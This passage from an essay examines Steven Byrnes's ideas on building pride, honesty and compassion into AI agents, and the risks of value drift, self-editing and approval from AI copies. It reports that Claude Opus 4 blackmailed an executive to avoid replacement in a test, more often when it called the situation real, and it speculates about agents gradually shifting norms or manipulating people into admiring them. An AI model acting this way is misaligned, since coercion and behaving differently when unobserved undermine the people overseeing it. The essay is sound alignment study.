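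The optimist also notes that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, but is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, he should dread the disagreement more. The optimist infers that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing to meet that standard, even in private.

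A commenter answered that Byrnes's confidence may include an expectation that his peers will eventually agree with him. Someone who expects this can put up with disapproval now for the sake of approval later. The two explanations would differ only for a person who was sure that nobody would ever agree. Byrnes says elsewhere that some people do stand by a principle even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. Such people may still imagine that God or a dead mentor approves.

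The two sides also disagree about what power does to people. The pessimist cites the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is a weak example because his government detained some opponents without trial, and because, as the leader of a small, trade-dependent country, he had to care what other governments and investors thought.

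Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives are "robust to extreme power imbalances, but it's not automatic." They arise only if the designers set up the agent's motives in a certain way. This conclusion is modest and so is the evidence for it, which consists mostly of his theory and the introspection of one man who describes himself as more neurotic than most people.

A second dispute in the dialogue is about slow change. The pessimist imagines an AI that wants people to feel bliss but also respects social norms. It might never break a norm but still shift the norms little by little until people accepted being drugged. An agent that wanted admiration could likewise gradually teach people that good manners require praising it. The optimist expects an agent that took pride in its character to notice this pattern and object to it. Byrnes thinks a suitable balance between the motives exists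 but does not know where it is.

### Two routes to pride

Byrnes's preferred setup depends on how a person comes to take pride in something. In his example, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the route Byrnes calls "person-first", Bob's friends and favorite celebrities think knowing about wine is impressive, so he learns about it to be like them. In the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves wine. When he meets someone who talks about it enthusiastically, his excitement about wine becomes admiration for that person. He then feels proud of being the kind of person his new idol would admire.

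Byrnes suspects that people like Bob also tend to feel that others share their excitement. In *Social drives 2*, he illustrates this with an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game. The adult keeps saying he doesn't care, but the boy beams anyway. At first Byrnes attributed this to a false belief about what other people like. That would be a problem for his plan, because a clever AI would soon correct the belief. Byrnes is unsure, but he now leans toward thinking that the boy's excitement affects how he feels about the adult without any false belief.

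The person-first route would give engineers some control, since they could choose whose approval the AI wants. But if they choose Hugh, he will sometimes approve because the AI was honest and sometimes because it merely seemed honest, and the AI will learn whatever earns his approval. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest first, because it will already be predicting how Hugh reacts. The result would be an agent that has something close to an ordinary status drive and is willing to lie for approval.

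He therefore prefers the desire-first route, which starts from a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding. He thinks his own scrupulous honesty grew out of these feelings, and he admits that he may like the idea partly because the AI would resemble him. He calls such an AI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found, even if they did not want to hear it. He expects the plan to fail, but every other plan he can think of seems worse.

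A love of understanding does not always make people honest with others. A poker player may love working out what cards her opponents hold and still bluff. Pride in honesty restrains ambition only when the ambition requires deceit. A superhuman agent could truthfully announce that it was taking over, so it would also need to take pride in respecting other people's wishes.

Byrnes suggests that compassion can also develop by the desire-first route. Everyone learns from experience that it is good to have compassionate people around, so they come to admire compassion and take pride in their own. But an agent that needed nothing from anyone would have much less of this experience. It might have to learn compassion while it was still weak enough to benefit from people's kindness.

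### Whose approval would matter

Byrnes's theory contains an argument for the pessimist that is missing from the dialogue. In *Social drives 2*, Approval Reward is stronger when the other person seems more important to us, so a compliment from a famous scientist can please someone far more than the same words from a stranger. People can also escape disapproval by not thinking about a critic, treating him as an enemy, or deciding that he doesn't matter.

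A superhuman agent's wish for human approval might weaken simply because no human could do much to help or harm it. It would then have less reason to brainwash people into admiring it, but also less reason to respect their wishes. Engineers might be able to prevent this. Byrnes suggests using software that recognizes particular people on video, so that the AI always treats their opinions as important.

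The agent might also seek approval from other AIs. One commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* asked what would happen if an AI cared about approval from all its copies instead of from humans. Its values could drift along with theirs. If a million copies admired one another for outwitting humans, each could feel proud and well liked.

Powerful people can get more approval by gentler means than altering anyone's brain. Byrnes notes that they can choose their company, and that flatterers are pleasant company. Approval Reward also makes the people around them badly want to please someone so important. A powerful agent could therefore end up surrounded by flattery without asking for it, and honest criticism would have to come from people it had not chosen.

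### Gut reactions that go out of date

The pessimist's last argument was that pride needs occasional correction from real praise and blame. Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether an AI should keep learning from them.

Suppose the AI's sense of right and wrong keeps adjusting to people's reactions. As its technology improves, those reactions become a worse guide. For example, an AI might learn to feel bad whenever someone looks betrayed. If it later discovered how to erase memories, its victims would no longer look betrayed, and it would come to feel that erasing memories is fine.

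Suppose engineers stop the learning once the AI has good reactions. The AI will continue to discover new things, and its old reactions may not cover them. For example, it might have learned to feel bad about saying false things but feel nothing about changing what people see through their smart glasses, even though both deceive people.

Byrnes finds both options unacceptable at first sight. He leans toward letting the AI keep learning, because humanity already lives that way. He hopes the AI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about most. The optimist suggests looking for whatever makes people need real-world correction and adjusting it in the AI. The pessimist doubts this is possible, and Byrnes does not settle the question.

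If good behavior depends on occasional correction, a fast agent could lose it quickly. In the earlier example of a fading norm, breaking the norm brings a gain of 10 and a discomfort that starts at 12. Suppose now that the discomfort falls by 1% each time the agent is tempted and nobody catches it. The discomfort drops below 10 after 19 temptations. A man tempted once a month would reach that point in 19 months, but if being caught once a year restored his discomfort to 12, he would never reach it. A thousand copies of an AI, each tempted once a month and all learning from one another's experience, would reach it in about 14 hours.

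### Whether pride needs an audience

Byrnes told a commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that pride depends on a lifetime of approval from other people, but that it is different from planning to win more approval. A proud person therefore doesn't need anyone to be watching now, but she may need to have had other people's approval in the past and to receive it again from time to time.

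In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes is fairly cautious about how long pride lasts in private. He thinks a woman who is sure nobody will find out will still feel some reluctance to break a norm, "at least in the short term", because the situation resembles others in which people caught her. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing the spider can't get out does not immediately stop the fear, but a person who sat on the box every day for a year would probably get used to it. If pride works the same way, it depends on the memory of an audience and may fade as that memory does.

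The desire-first route might make pride more durable. Suppose Alex learns that Hugh, his role model for honesty, has been lying for years. If Alex was honest mainly because he admired Hugh, his pride in being honest should weaken. If he came to admire Hugh because he already loved the truth, he should think less of Hugh and stay honest. Researchers could test this by asking people how they came to value honesty, then following those whose role models were later disgraced. But these people would still have friends and colleagues, so the study would not show whether their honesty would last without them.

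The same commenter, thinking mainly of philosophy and long-term strategy, doubted that imagined approval motivates many people in those fields, since they seem to want approval from living colleagues. The commenter also saw no way to correct an imagined judge whose standards diverged from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he does not need this kind of pride to be common. If a few people sometimes act on it, then a brain can produce it, and he can try to learn how. That is a fair argument that such an agent is possible, but it gives engineers little help in producing one reliably. The commenter also suggested that some people may do good partly because their intelligence is limited, in which case a more capable copy of them might behave worse.

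Current AI systems offer evidence about the effect of being watched, but hardly any about status. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested language models in a fictional company, where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements, the comparison does not prove that its belief changed its behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Neither finding shows a status drive, since training may have rewarded models for behaving better in tests without giving them any wish for admiration. Researchers do not yet seem to have an established measure of status-seeking in language-model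 agents. One test would let an agent choose between doing a task well anonymously and doing it less well with its name attached, when the credit could not help it achieve any other goal.

### Whether the agent would keep its motives

An artificial agent might be able to rewrite its own motives, which people can do only crudely, with drugs or therapy. Byrnes's argument about the imagined judge applies here too. An agent judges a proposed edit to itself by its present motives, not the ones it would have afterward. If it is proud of its honesty, a plan to delete that pride will seem shameful, even though the edited agent would feel no shame.

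Byrnes also thinks that people's wishes about their own character tend to follow what their friends and idols admire. Someone whose friends admire studious people may regard her love of reading as her true self and her restlessness as a fault to fix. An agent might likewise see its own status drive as a fault and remove it if it admired modest people, or remove its scruples if it admired conquerors.

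The argument works only if the agent's pride outweighs its desire for admiration. Suppose an agent could win admiration that it now values at 10 by deleting its honesty. If pride gives it an aversion of 15 to the change, it keeps its honesty. If the aversion is only 6, it makes the change and can no longer regret it. Self-editing could therefore make a slightly stronger motive permanently dominant. Engineers would have to get the balance right before the agent could edit itself.

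An agent could also lose its scruples without deciding to. It might stop thinking about critics who made it feel bad, or train a new version of itself that turned out slightly less honest, then let that version train the next. One commenter on *Notes on technical alignment* proposed that the AI have a model of where a series of changes would lead, so that it could refuse an early step that would end in torture. The commenter added that the AI must not use this foresight to protect every accidental quirk it started with, and should keep some motive to defer to human feedback.

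In a footnote, Byrnes writes that he thinks an AI built on any of his plans would keep its motives even when it could change them, if the plan worked at all, though he adds that he did not think about it very carefully. His theory supports fairly well the claim that an agent would refuse to become dishonest on purpose, but it gives less reason to think the agent would resist gradual change. A superhuman agent might have to keep its scruples through thousands of small revisions, with nobody else able to make it reverse them.
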